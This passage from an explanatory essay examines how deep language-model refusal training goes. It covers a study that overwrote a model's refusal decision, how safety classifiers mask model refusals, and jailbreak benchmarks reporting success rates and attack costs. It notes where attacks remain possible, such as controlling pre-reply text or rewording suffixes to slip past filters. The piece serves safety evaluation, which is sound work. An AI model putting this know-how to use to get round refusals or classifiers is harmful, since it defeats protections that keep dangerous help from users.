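That paper also measured the KL divergence between the model with safety training and the one without. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision, and then faded. So the training moved most of its influence to a stage before the reply, where the model has many tokens to work out what the user wants, rather than extending it evenly through the answer.

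*ShallowDefend* concludes that this removes the single point of attack that shallow refusal creates, but its own test gives some reason for doubt. When the researchers overwrote the model's decision, the reply became safer or less safe, depending on which they chose. The training had also made the reply itself more resistant, so the decision wasn't the only protection, but it still strongly influenced the reply. Someone who controls the text before the reply could therefore still attack the decision. The assessment may be a real obstacle for someone who can only send a message, especially if the model restates an oddly worded request in plain terms before deciding.

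### Was it the model that refused?

With most leading commercial models, a refusal may come from a separate classifier rather than the model itself. Companies often place these classifiers around a model, where they can block a request before the model reads it or stop an answer before the user sees it. The user gets no harmful answer whether the model refuses or a classifier blocks the exchange, but a classifier's block is not evidence of how deep the model's refusal training goes.

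An outside tester could measure the same 2% jailbreak success rate in two hypothetical systems. In the first, the model refuses 60% of attempts and a filter stops 95% of the rest. In the second, there is no filter and the model refuses 98% on its own. If the filter failed, the first system's success rate would rise to 40%.

The most recent comparison of current models, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), introduces a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. One tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index gives the most weight to refusing harmful requests, but it also rewards models for answering harmless requests of the same type, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

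Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined attacker would face in each case. But the overall scores therefore compare commercial models plus any filters with open-weight models alone, so a higher score for a commercial model isn't evidence of better refusal training. Artificial Analysis looks separately at whether the service or the model refused, which is more relevant to how deep refusal training goes than the overall scores are.

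Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, the estimate is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 51% at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one. The real chances should be lower, because some requests and attacks are much more likely to succeed than others.

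FAR.AI measures how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models differed by more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. These costs are useful measures of how well the whole system resists misuse, but a high cost could reflect a good filter, deep refusal training or both.

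Filters can also distort tests of fragility. If a jailbreak stops working on a commercial service after an edit, the edit may have restored the model's refusal, or it may have made the prompt look suspicious to a classifier. An edit that makes a nonsense suffix look more normal could instead get the prompt past the filter without changing how the model would respond. Researchers can avoid the problem by running open-weight models without filters, which is partly why so much of the evidence comes from these models. For commercial models, they need the company to record which component stopped each request, or to let them test the model with its filters turned off.
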